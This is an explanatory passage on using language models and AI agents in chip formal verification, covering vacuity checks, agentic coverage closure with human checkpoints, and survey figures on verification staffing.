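Some developers also use language models for checks that formal tools can do more reliably. *LASA* (2025), on security properties, includes a prompt for a model to check its own properties against nine conditions for vacuity. Read literally, the prompt lets a property pass unless it meets all nine. A formal tool can check at least the simplest case, whether the precondition ever occurs, without relying on the model's judgement.

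### What engineers check before sign-off

Sign-off is the decision that a design is ready for the next stage, and eventually for manufacturing. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system meant to speed up sign-off. AI agents write properties and fill gaps in coverage, another agent reviews the properties, and people step in at selected checkpoints. If these people look mainly at the coverage figure, they could approve properties that only describe what the circuit already does.

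*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) recommends involving an engineer from the earliest stages of a design. The engineer would specify the intended behavior and approve or reject the AI's repairs. When a specification is incomplete or contradictory, the agents would ask for clarification instead of guessing. This would direct human effort to the questions a proof leaves open, but it is a recommendation, not a finding about how engineers behave.

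*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by the Wilson Research Group, sponsored by Siemens EDA, which sells verification software. The study found that chip projects had an average of more than 14 verification engineers at their peak, compared with about 12 design engineers, who spent about half their time on verification. On those figures, verification took up roughly three-quarters of the engineers' time at the peak of a project.

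Chip companies therefore still employed many people to check designs decades after formal tools came into use. But verification in the survey includes writing tests, running simulations and tracking down failures as well as formal proofs. The figures Zheng and colleagues cite don't show how much time engineers spend reading specifications and assumptions, or how projects that use formal proofs compare with projects that don't.
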